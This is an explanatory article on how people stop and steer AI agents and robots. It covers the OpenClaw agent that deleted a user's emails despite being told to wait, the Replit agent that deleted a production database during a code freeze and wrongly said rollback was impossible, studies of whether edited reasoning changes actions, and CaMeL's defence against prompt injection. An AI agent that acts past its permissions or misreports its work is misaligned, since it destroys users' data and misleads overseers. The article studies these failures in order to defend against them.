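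0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The small inbox tested whether the model would follow an instruction it could read, but not whether the model could still read that instruction later. More weeks with the same 50 emails would not have tested that either.

Compaction would also explain why the agent kept working instead of losing track of the task. A summary that kept the job of clearing out old mail but dropped the condition about approval would leave the model with no reason to wait. The keep list in the agent's commands fits this explanation, since it shows that some of the sorting had survived.

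But this explanation of the cause is Yue's, and she had doubts about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She wrote that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't figured that part out yet.

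The agent's apology is only weak evidence against Yue's diagnosis. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces the exchange, in which Yue asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act until she approved, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have given that answer whether or not the original was still in its context. The summary that the harness wrote would be much better evidence, but none of these accounts quotes it.

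After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into its memory file. According to Tom's Hardware, this file effectively survives compaction, like the file that Anthropic recommends for lasting rules. This is a sensible remedy for a lost instruction because it ensures that the model can read the rule, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

### A message to the model and a command to the harness

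A user's message to OpenClaw first reaches the Gateway, a part of the harness. If the message is a recognised command, the Gateway carries it out itself. For example, `/stop` makes it abort the run. Any other text is added to the context, where the model considers it along with everything else there. Users type both kinds of message into the same chat box, and the two look much the same to them.

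An ordinary message also has to wait, as it does in Claude Code. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness adds the message to the context only after running every tool call the model has already issued. The delay hardly matters for a short search, but a shell command that loops through an inbox until nothing old is left may remove the last old email before "do not do that" reaches the model.

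OpenClaw calls this arrangement "steering". It became the default only at the end of April 2026, according to realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), a set of third-party notes on the software. Earlier in the year, OpenClaw by default collected messages and gave them to the model after the current run had finished. If Yue had left that setting alone, the model may not have read any of her four messages while it was deleting her mail. This is only a possibility, because her version and settings are unknown, but it would change the usual reading of the incident, in which an agent saw three orders to stop and disobeyed them.

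### Which words stopped the agent in February 2026

OpenClaw had a way to stop the agent from a phone. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes a reply to Yue on X explaining that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. The article also notes that her screenshots never show her sending that word alone.

The program's code supports the reply. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change made around the time of Yue's posts, shows the old and new lists of stop phrases. Before the change, the Gateway aborted a run if the whole message was `/stop` or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Capitalization didn't matter, but a message with additional words would not match. None of Yue's four messages was on the list, so a harness with this code would have treated all of them as conversation.

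The project then added many more stop phrases in test version 2026.2.24, including some in several other languages, and made the Gateway accept punctuation at the end (OpenClaw, 2026). The version's notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example, which suggests that Yue's case prompted the change. The table shows what the Gateway does with a message that contains only the given words.

| Whole message | Before the change | Version 2026.2.24 | Documentation of October 2026 |
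|---|---|---|---|
| stop | Aborts the run | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| wait | Aborts the run | Aborts the run | Not listed |
| do not do that | Goes to the model | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| stop don't do anything | Goes to the model | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| stop openclaw | Goes to the model | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |

All three of Yue's orders would now work exactly as she worded them. Her question about what the agent was doing would still go to the model, as it should.

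The matching remains strict for good reason. A program that aborted whenever "stop" appeared anywhere in a message would also abort on "don't stop until you have checked every folder". "Wait" used to be on the list, but OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* no longer includes it, perhaps because people often say it without wanting to end anything.

Any fixed list of stop phrases will still miss some. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the documented list, although a frightened user could easily write it. OpenClaw passes unlisted phrases to the model without warning that it hasn't aborted anything. A separate stop button avoids this problem because users don't have to guess the right phrase. OpenClaw has one in its browser interface, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

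Users can choose how the harness treats their other messages. In the "interrupt" setting that OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes, any new message aborts the current run before the model reads the message. This would have stopped the deletion at 6:00, when Yue asked her first question, provided that the agent wasn't running something in the background. But a user could no longer add a helpful remark without ending the work. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes a similar choice for the company's coding agent. Users can send a message into the current turn, which is the default, or hold it for the next turn, but neither option is a stop command.

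### Running to the machine

Yue said that running to the Mac mini was like defusing a bomb. Her run was also a new case of "running researcher syndrome", though she was trying to save a mailbox rather than stop a robot heading the wrong way.

The robots that Gat described acted on outdated information about the world. If Yue's diagnosis is right, her agent had a similar problem, because it acted on a context that no longer held her instructions.

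The remedies are opposite, though, because Gat wanted stored information in the controller to expire soon, while Yue's instruction should have lasted for the whole job. An agent should replace old test results with new ones but keep a prohibition until the user lifts it. Nothing guarantees that a model will distinguish between the two when it writes a summary.

Pressing a robot's emergency stop and killing the processes on the Mac mini both worked regardless of what the planner or the model output. But both had to be done at the machine, so a person who was somewhere else had to get there first. Unlike the model, the researcher's robot could damage only the corridor it was in.

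### The Replit database

Compaction can't be the whole explanation for agents that ignore standing instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent could not change anything without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that deleted the app's live production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Windows Central describes the loss as a company's code base, but Lemkin's complaint was about the database.

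Lemkin said he had given the instruction repeatedly. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again soon after he complained, and he concluded that Replit gave him no way to enforce one. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Like the apology to Yue, this explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model that has just read an accusation will write a plausible confession whatever led to the command.

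Yue's instruction had reportedly dropped out of the context, but Lemkin's was probably still there, because he kept repeating it, and the agent disobeyed anyway. Nobody outside the company could check what was in the model's context when it wrote the command, so Lemkin's instruction could also have been lost. Even so, a memory file would be a much less convincing remedy for Lemkin than for Yue, because he had already been putting the rule back into the context by hand.

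Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent building an app would not work on the database the app's customers used. Masad also said Replit was working on a mode for planning without changing the code.

The separation is the more important of the two because it works even if the agent ignores a freeze or never learns of one. If the agent runs the same command against a development database, the developer loses test data and customers notice nothing.

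Separate data doesn't remove all the risk, because the finished work eventually has to reach the live system. A change that deletes a column of the test database will delete the same column in production once somebody releases it. But releases happen much less often than tool calls, and a person can spend an hour reviewing one while the live system keeps running. Requiring a person's approval for each release is a much better way to intervene than the code freeze was, as long as the agent has no other route to production.

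### Limits that hold without the model's cooperation

The bluntest way to stop an agent is to end its process. Without the harness, the model can't read results or issue another call, whatever its last output said. But someone has to notice the problem first and be able to reach the process. A user who has given an agent access to a mailbox can often also revoke that access through the mail provider, even from a phone. Finding the right page takes time, so it is better to practise revoking access before it becomes urgent.

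Restricted credentials work without anyone having to react. A credential is the key or token a program uses to log in to a service, and the service decides what each one permits. Google offers a read-only permission for Gmail, which would have been enough for Yue's request that the agent only suggest what to archive or delete. With a read-only credential, the agent could still have lost her instruction and written the same commands, but Google's servers would have rejected them all. She could have kept a more powerful credential for the accounts where she wanted the agent to archive mail. However, she would have had to carry out the accepted suggestions herself or grant wider access for the last step.

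A sandbox on Yue's Mac mini could protect the other files there, but it would do little to protect the inbox if the agent inside had network access and a credential that allowed deletion, because the emails were on Google's computers. A sandbox would have protected Lemkin's database only if it had kept the agent from connecting to the live system.

OpenClaw has settings for several of these limits. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* describes options to run shell commands in a sandbox, to refuse them entirely or to allow only those on a list. The list has to be specific, because allowing all of `gog`, the command-line program Yue's agent used to search her mail, would also have allowed any deleting that `gog` can do. The harness can also ask for approval before running a command, which would have held the first deletion until Yue answered. For installations that several people share, OpenClaw recommends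 sandboxing every session, limiting file access to the working folder, offering fewer tools and keeping personal accounts off the machine.

All these limits depend on somebody setting them up correctly, and several misconfigured boundaries failed to contain agents in 2026.

Permissions are also less precise than instructions. A user can tell a model "Don't delete anything I might need for my taxes," but that is nearly impossible to express as a permission because the credential can only forbid all deletion or allow all of it. It therefore makes sense to give the agent the detailed instruction in words and use permissions to protect whatever the user couldn't bear to lose if the agent didn't follow it.

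### After the stop

A stop prevents further steps but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the user stops the shop's agent after it has corrected `prices.py` but before it has removed the old workaround, the shop's invoices will be wrong, which is worse than if the agent had finished the job or never started it. Version control can restore the files, but it can't take back an invoice already sent to a customer.

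Some work may continue after the stop. In OpenClaw, `/stop` aborts the current run, clears the messages waiting behind it and stops any subagents that the run started. OpenClaw clears the waiting messages first because one of them might otherwise start new work in a session that was only partly stopped. Background processes need a separate command. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end the ones it started, so a complete stop again depends on the model. The Gateway handles another command, `!stop`, itself, but that command belongs to a group of shell commands that are off by default.

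Killing everything on the computer, as Yue did, ends the background processes too, but it can't recall a request that has already reached another company's server. If the agent has asked a mail service to trash 500 messages in one request, the service may well finish after the agent has been killed.

The context usually remains after `/stop` too, including the old plan, the reasoning and a record of the abort. If the user writes only "carry on, but be careful", the model may return to the same plan, so it is safer to explain what was wrong or start a new session. The TaskBoard software looked again for objects that a person might have moved, but a coding agent may reread changed files only if the model generates that step or the user asks for it.

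The user also needs to find out what the agent changed, and the agent may be a poor source for that. After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

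## Robots run by one model: does editing the written plan change the action?

A user who stops a coding agent and explains what went wrong relies on the new text to change what the model does next. In the shop example, which uses invented numbers, a new plan lowered the chance of the wrong edit only from 96% to 60%. Researchers have measured the real effect on robots, where they can repeat the same scene, change only the words and see which object the arm picks up.

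These robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into motor commands. Many recent models write a subtask or a few sentences of reasoning before the robot moves. Some robots use one model to produce both the text and the motor commands, while others use two.

### A subtask in words, then a second of movement

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built by the company Physical Intelligence that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes it was not trained in. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", the model writes a subtask such as "pick up pillow", then produces a chunk of 50 motor commands that lasts one second if run in full. It writes subtasks less often than it produces chunks, so planning and acting run at different speeds, as they did in 3T.

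Let *ℓ* be the overall instruction, *m* the subtask, *o* the camera images and joint positions, and *a* the chunk of commands. Black and colleagues split the model's output into two steps:

P(*a*, *m* | *o*, *ℓ*) = P(*a* | *o*, *m*) × P(*m* | *o*, *ℓ*)

The action depends on the subtask and the observation, but not directly on the overall instruction. This has the same form as the layered robot's *a* = *E*(*p*, *s*), where the subtask is the plan *p* and the observation is the state *s*. A person who replaces the subtask therefore replaces all the task wording that the action depends on. In a coding agent, the goal, the old reasoning and the history would still be there after the plan was replaced.

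What the robot observes can still keep the edit from changing the action. Engineers let the delivery robot's middle layer use its whisker to steer around obstacles but not to pick a new destination. In π0.5, training determines how the images affect the action, and they may affect which task the robot does as well as how it does it. If a mug beside a sink nearly always ended up in the sink during training, the model may put it there whatever the subtask is.

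*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) measured this problem in simulation by giving robots instructions that no longer matched the task they had learned in a scene. π0.5 still completed the learned task in 60.9% of trials, and another model, OpenVLA-OFT, did so in 78.6%. The test changed the instruction rather than a subtask partway through a run, but in both cases the text and the images can favor different actions.

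### When a person supplied the subtasks

Black and colleagues also had a human expert write the subtasks while π0.5 produced the movements. They compared this with several automatic methods on four chores: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. The robot earned points for each stage it completed.

Black and colleagues had included the expert as an upper bound, but the robot scored higher with π0.5's own subtasks. The second-best automatic method wrote no subtasks during the run, although its training had included them. GPT-4, prompted with a list of common subtasks, did worst. Black and colleagues suggest that π0.5 learned strategies that help its own movements succeed, which could also explain why it beat the expert.

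Taking over the top layer this way is much easier than with anything the TaskBoard offered, since the person needs only ordinary phrases. Physical Intelligence also collected training data this way, by having experts steer the robot through chores one subtask at a time. Performance fell significantly when the researchers left those examples out.

The test is weaker evidence about control. The expert and the robot had the same goal, to get the dishes into the sink, and the score counted dishes without measuring whether the robot followed the expert's subtasks. Since the robot did well without any written subtasks, some of the expert's may have called for movements it would have made anyway. In a stricter test, the expert would ask for something the scene doesn't suggest, such as putting a dirty plate back in the cupboard, and the score would be how often the robot did it.

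### How much of π0.5 is one model?

π0.5 has a main network of about 2 billion parameters, which reads the images and writes the subtask, and an "action expert" of 300 million, which produces the final movements. The action expert has its own weights, and Physical Intelligence added it only in the second stage of training. Below it, simple feedback controllers move the joints to the positions it requests, without any collision detection. So even this robot has a conventional fast layer at the bottom.

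The action expert isn't a separate layer in Gat's sense, because it receives the main network's internal activations as well as the finished subtask. Information flows only from the main network to the action expert. A person can read and replace the subtask, but the action expert also receives the activations that represent the images, and nobody can read those the way an engineer could read coordinates.

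Other robots use one model to choose the steps and a separate one to carry them out. Black and colleagues list *Hi Robot* (2025) among these designs, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also has one model instruct another. The instruction passes between two programs, so ordinary software could hold it until a person has read it. This gives the person a separate point at which to intervene, but the intervention may not change the action, because the second model also receives camera images and could act on those instead of the instruction.

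Physical Intelligence has since produced a successor, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) calls "steerable". How steerable such a model is depends on what it does when the words and the scene conflict.

### One correction per run

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski, Chen and colleagues ran an early test of editing a robot's reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a fixed sequence before each movement: the task in its own words, a plan, the current subtask, a direction such as "move left", and the positions of the gripper and the objects. A person can spot a mistake in any of these parts. In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the text showed that the robot had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver.

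The correction test used three kinds of difficult task, on which the robot's average success rate was 32%. A person could interrupt each run once and say something like "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to include the remark, and the robot used the corrected text for the next five steps. With these corrections, the average success rate rose to 80%.

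ChatGPT also added one correction per run to the instruction given to two models that wrote no reasoning, but they benefited less. This is good evidence for the advantage that ReAct's single edited run suggested, since the same kind of sentence could correct the robot's interpretation of the scene or its next movement.

This doesn't show that the robot follows whatever somebody writes. The person chose when to interrupt and often knew a fact the robot had wrong, such as where the screwdriver was. "Release the mushroom now" is also closer to a motor command than to a change of plan. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the model could write a plan and then not follow it, though they found that the reasoning and the actions usually agreed.

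### The stove and the cream cheese box

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested how much a robot's written reasoning affects its actions by making the reasoning conflict with the instruction. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. A program swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The robot attempted ten simulated tabletop tasks 60 times each under every condition.

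| Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with unedited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong object | 20.8 points lower |
| Wrong object | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Wrong object | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction, or about 56%. Success rose in all ten tasks, so the edited text clearly affected the movements. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the robot would score only 5 to 15 points below the unedited runs, and the actual gap was 38.

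The wrong instruction was still in the context, which probably explains much of that gap. The way the reasoning was inserted may also have contributed. When Trinh and colleagues put the robot's own reasoning back unchanged at a single moment, the next movement changed by up to about a quarter of its largest shift in position. They didn't measure the effect on success.

They also inserted new, correct reasoning every time the robot was about to write its own, which could mean 30 times in a 300-step run. No human supervisor could keep that up. Zawalski's operators made one correction and then let the robot continue, which is much closer to what a person could do at work.

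Another model might have behaved differently. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which GraspVLA was given reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. Changing such a robot's instruction while leaving the old reasoning in place would apparently have no effect. People couldn't tell the two kinds of model apart by reading their output, because both write fluent reasoning before they act.

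Editing a robot's written reasoning can misdirect it as well as correct it. In the first row of the table, false reasoning lowered success even though the person's instruction was right. An attacker who could rewrite the reasoning before the robot acted on it could misdirect the robot without access to the robot itself or its cameras.

### Better reasoning, same movements

An October 2026 study of the same robot model, *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found much less effect. Karnik, Lee and colleagues trained a second model to estimate, word by word, whether the reasoning would be correct. When the estimate was low, their system made words that led towards correct reasoning more likely. DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and its statements about what to do next went from 68.8% to 85.9%, but its success over 1,509 simulated runs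 hardly changed.

In one example, the robot wrote that it had grasped a box of cream cheese when it was still reaching for the box. Karnik and colleagues corrected the statement and the intention that followed from it, and the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

Trinh's swaps changed which object the text named, while Karnik's corrections often concerned the stage the robot had reached. Karnik and colleagues summarise Trinh's tests as showing that the model's movements respond to object names but not to the order of steps or to words about position. If so, a supervisor could redirect this robot from the stove to the bowl, but telling it to do the second step first would achieve little. That is a serious limitation, because the order of steps is a large part of a plan.

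Another difference is that the instruction in Karnik's runs was already correct. The robot could identify the right object from the instruction and its own position from the cameras, so correct reasoning added little new information.

Karnik and colleagues got a better result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning included only the green light for traffic going straight. With corrected reasoning, the car slowed towards a stop, and the error in its predicted path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. Across the driving tests, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, the collision rate fell by 30.4%.

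The researchers picked those 300 because the car had strayed more than 30 metres from the correct path without help. When the worst runs are repeated, the results will often look better by chance. But the researchers' method also beat a comparison that generated four pieces of reasoning and used the best, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

A person could not have made these corrections in time. Even the automatic version took about 2.3 seconds per decision on a fast processor, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 32 metres in that time.

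### A car that plans to yield and doesn't brake

Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't always do what it has written, either. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. Its reasoning responded properly to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its planned path did in 15.4%. Both responded properly, with the path following from the reasoning, in only 4.6%. The model had not seen generated images in training, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

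Mismatches were less common on ordinary footage, but still frequent. Foutter and colleagues trained driving models that write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "turn right" before planning a path. When they rewarded a model only for an accurate path, the path matched the written manoeuvre in 73.6% of German test scenes. In about a quarter of scenes, a person who approved the written manoeuvre would have approved one that the planned path did not follow.

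With an added reward for consistency, scored by a separate model, the match between manoeuvre and path rose to 82.5%, while the average path error grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32. Gemini both labelled the scoring model's training examples and judged the results, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was. It did agree fairly well with human annotators in a check of 100 examples, though.

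Training a model to drive better doesn't necessarily make its driving depend more on its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes. One version had additional training on driving quality, which often improved its path even where its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

### Edited reasoning in language models

Similar experiments on language models began with question answering. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) worked with Claude models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

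How much the reasoning mattered varied widely from task to task, and more capable models often relied on it less. That may be because a strong model can answer easy questions without written reasoning, so editing its text could still steer it on harder tasks. Trinh and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues arguing that when a model cannot solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the necessary steps have to appear there. In their experiment, forcing a wrong step into the reasoning changed the answer to match. A long software repair is more like a task that needs written reasoning than like a quiz question, so edits may well affect a coding agent more than the 2023 results suggest.

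*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to the shop's situation because its models choose actions. The researchers took 396 pairs of decisions in which the model had chosen different actions. They gave the model the prompt from one decision and the reasoning from the other, then made it choose immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the reasoning it was given, and 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt.

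A second test looked at 201 cases in which the inserted text favoured a different action from the one the model eventually took. The effect depended on how strongly the model already preferred its own action:

| Probability of the model's own action before the edit | Share of edits after which the model preferred the inserted action |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
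| 95% or more | 62.5% |

The shop's agent was 96% likely to edit the tests, so it would belong in the last row. The measured effect there is larger than in the invented example, where the agent still preferred its old action after the user replaced the plan. But the researchers changed the reasoning, which a Codex user cannot do, and made the model choose immediately. A coding agent that can keep reasoning after an edit may return to its first idea. The figures suggest that a correction works better before the agent has decided what to do.

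Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced them, which is a separate question from whether they respond to edits. A model may leave an influence out of its reasoning and still respond to an edit of what it did write, but the supervisor will then have trouble knowing what to edit. If the shop's agent changes the tests because an old comment in the code recommended it, but never mentions the comment, the user will probably correct the wrong thing.

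### What would make an edit binding

Foutter and colleagues strictly define what it means for reasoning to govern the action. If somebody changes the written manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera images must have no other route for restoring the original choice. Taken literally, this definition would make the action depend only on the last thing the model wrote. No robot could grasp a cup that way, because "pick up the cup" doesn't specify the cup's position to the nearest millimetre. Layered robots didn't meet this standard either, since *E* used the sensed state as well as the plan. In practice, it is enough if the text determines what the robot does and the observation affects only how it does it.

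Hiding the rest of the context is one way to get closer to this. π0.5 hides the overall instruction when generating actions, which is why replacing the subtask changes so much. A coding agent could pass a single approved step to a fresh context that contains none of the old reasoning. But the agent would still need to read the code, and three failing invoice tests could suggest the wrong repair again, just as a sink suggests dirty dishes.

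Training can make the model use the words it receives. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) traces some failures to training data in which one instruction nearly always went with one movement. A robot can succeed on such data by memorising the movement, without combining the instruction with what is in front of it. The paper proposes adding scenes in which the same instruction requires a different action. For editable plans, it would also be useful to pair the same scene with many different subtasks, including unlikely ones, so that the model could not guess the action from the images.

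*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) rewards a robot when its movements match the motion and positions described in its reasoning. Foutter's consistency reward works on the same principle. Both rewards make agreement between text and actions more likely, but Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can produce consistent text and actions without using the text to compute the actions. Such a model would seem to follow its written plan until a person edited the plan and the actions didn't change to match.

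A check outside the model doesn't depend on what the model learned. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot whose written plans were nearly always right for familiar tasks. Most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out those plans. The system in the paper generates several possible movements for each step, simulates the results and has a separate vision-language model pick the one that best matches the written plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks. If a person edited the plan, the same check would favour movements that fit the edit. But it can only choose among the movements the model proposes, and it needs a simulator that can predict their results well enough.

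### From the kitchen to the codebase

Household tasks are short, with π0.5's chores mostly taking two to five minutes and the longest lasting 10 to 15. A model is less likely to follow all of a longer plan. For example, if it follows each step of an edited plan with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it will follow all of a five-step plan about 77% of the time but all of a 50-step plan only about 8% of the time. These figures may be about right for how often a run will match what the person wrote, but they are too low as a forecast of success because a coding agent can recover from some departures.

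The robots also keep less of their history in context. DeepThinkVLA rewrites its reasoning every ten movements, and Black and colleagues describe π0.5's context as modest. An edit to the text therefore competes with the instruction and the current images for influence over the action, but not with 200 earlier steps of reasoning. This design also makes corrections short-lived, so Zawalski's team held the edited reasoning in place for five steps and Trinh's team reinserted it each time. In a coding agent, a correction stays in context until compaction, along with the reasoning it was meant to replace.

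People can more easily see when a robot has ignored an edit than when a coding agent has. If an arm reaches for the hammer instead of the screwdriver, the person sees the mistake within seconds and can interrupt again. In the shop, an agent with the plan "correct the rounding" might change the right function in a way that fails only for refunds, and nobody would notice until a customer complained. That plan leaves dozens of decisions to the model, far more than "pick up the plate", which leaves little to decide besides the movement.

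The robot results are still relevant to software, where experiments are easier to repeat. A researcher can save the shop's files and the agent's context at step 6, replace the plan and let the agent continue. Restoring both and repeating the run a hundred times would show how often the agent edits the tests. This would take far less work than resetting a kitchen each time, and it would replace the invented 60% with a measured figure for that model and task.

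## Putting a boundary back between planning and acting: CaMeL and Magentic-UI

Editing a written plan reliably changes what happens next if ordinary software carries out the plan, as it does in Google DeepMind's CaMeL. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL to protect agents from instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data. An agent that reads such an instruction may obey it, so CaMeL never shows the data to the model that plans. The plan is also a good place for a person to intervene. Microsoft's Magentic-UI keeps the plan in plain words and has models carry it out, but gives the user more chances to step in.

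### A program that pays an invoice

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a paper supplier, or to email her if it is over 500 dollars. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but not the invoice. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the invoice.
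3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a reading model. This second model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a number.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a set of policies and either runs it or refuses it.

The program might be:

```
invoice = latest_invoice("Harlow Paper")
amount = ask_reader("Total due", invoice, number)
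if amount <= 500:
    pay("Harlow Paper", amount)
else:
    email_owner("Please check this invoice", amount)
```

The two-model split comes from a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, and CaMeL adds the interpreter's checks. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a value computed from the invoice inherits the invoice's labels. A policy is a short Python function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that a policy might let the agent email known addresses freely but ask the user before emailing an unknown one.

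The reading model can still make mistakes. If it reads 4,500 dollars as 450, the interpreter will pay 450 without emailing the owner. The reading model's answers can determine which branch the program takes, much as a sensor reading can in a robot, but they can't add a step that the planning model didn't write.

### Changing a number before the program runs

When the planning model finishes, the program is complete but none of it has run. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that a person can inspect or approve the plan at this stage. If the owner changes the limit from 500 dollars to 200, an invoice for 300 dollars will produce an email instead of a payment. Any reason the planning model had for choosing 500 won't affect the result, because the interpreter has only the program.

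This restores the layered robot's *a* = *E*(*p*, *s*), where *p* is now the program, *s* the values it has collected and *E* the interpreter. In a single-model agent, the new limit would compete with the old one elsewhere in the context. The owner can also see every tool call the program could make. This program can pay at most once, because `pay` appears once and not in a loop. A plan approved in Claude Code's plan mode does not restrict tool calls in this way.

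However, the owner would need to know how to read code, and might have to read a lot of it. Foerster and colleagues counted an average of 52 lines and five tool calls in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Their own version of CaMeL operates a computer through its screen, and its programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every cookie banner or failed click that might occur, and about half of these steps never run. At three seconds a line, a person would need under three minutes to read an AgentDojo program and more than ten to read one for the screen.

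Software can do some of this reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a map of its possible paths and searches the map for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and writes a new program. For example, the shop could require an entry in the accounts after every payment. CaMeL's ordinary policies can't easily enforce this rule, because they check each call as it happens, and the entry hasn't been made yet when `pay` runs. The owner could write a few such rules once instead of reading every program. But the software treats every loop as one that may run any number of times, so it will reject some safe programs.

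Enforcement by code also depends on the code being correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays the same and keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals something about the balance.

CaMeL leaves a further gap when several agents work together. If one agent's program copies text from an invoice into its request to another agent, the second agent's planning model reads that text as part of its instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having agents send instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This makes a request between agents more like the coordinates that the delivery robot's top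 layer sent, because the second planning model never receives the untrusted text.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Paying the invoice suits CaMeL because the owner and the planning model can specify the steps in advance, even though neither has the amount. Fixing the shop's failing tests is much harder to plan this way because the planning model has no information about which tests will fail, which file contains the fault or what the faulty line looks like, and CaMeL prevents it from getting that information.

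The planning model could write a program that runs the tests, asks the reading model for a repair, applies the repair and runs the tests again. The interpreter would carry out that program exactly, but the reading model would make the important decision of what to change. If it answered that the two tests were out of date and supplied new values for them, the program would edit the tests. The owner would, in effect, have approved whatever the reading model suggested.

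A more careful program could refuse any repair outside `prices.py`. That would protect the tests, but the agent also needs to remove the old workaround from the invoice code, and the planning model can't know that the workaround exists. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of the design, because a planner can't write a sequence of actions that depends on data it can't see.

One way around this is to put the owner between two programs. The first would run the tests and report the results to her, and she would then ask for a specific repair. The planning model would learn about the fault only through her new request. This keeps the separation, but she would have to do much of the sequencer's work herself, and she might have to step in many times during a long repair.

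### What the separation costs in finished tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In later tests by other researchers, it has been much better at stopping attacks than at finishing tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, and they had an interest in the result.

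Without CaMeL, the five models tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues completed an average of 71% of the same 97 tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 88.7%. The difference from 30% doesn't show how much CaMeL lowers success, because the two studies used different set-ups. Peters-Gill and colleagues made a direct comparison on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator divides professional tasks among four subagents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered success on 112 tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which implies about 27 points for the other three. The rule about separate instructions and data lowered success by another 3.2 points on average.

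Stronger models seem to lose less because they are better at writing a complete program in advance. If so, the newest models may lose less still, though the pattern wasn't perfectly regular. The planning model also needs to know in advance what each tool's output looks like, whereas an ordinary agent can run the tool and look. The researchers therefore had to add this information to the tool descriptions.

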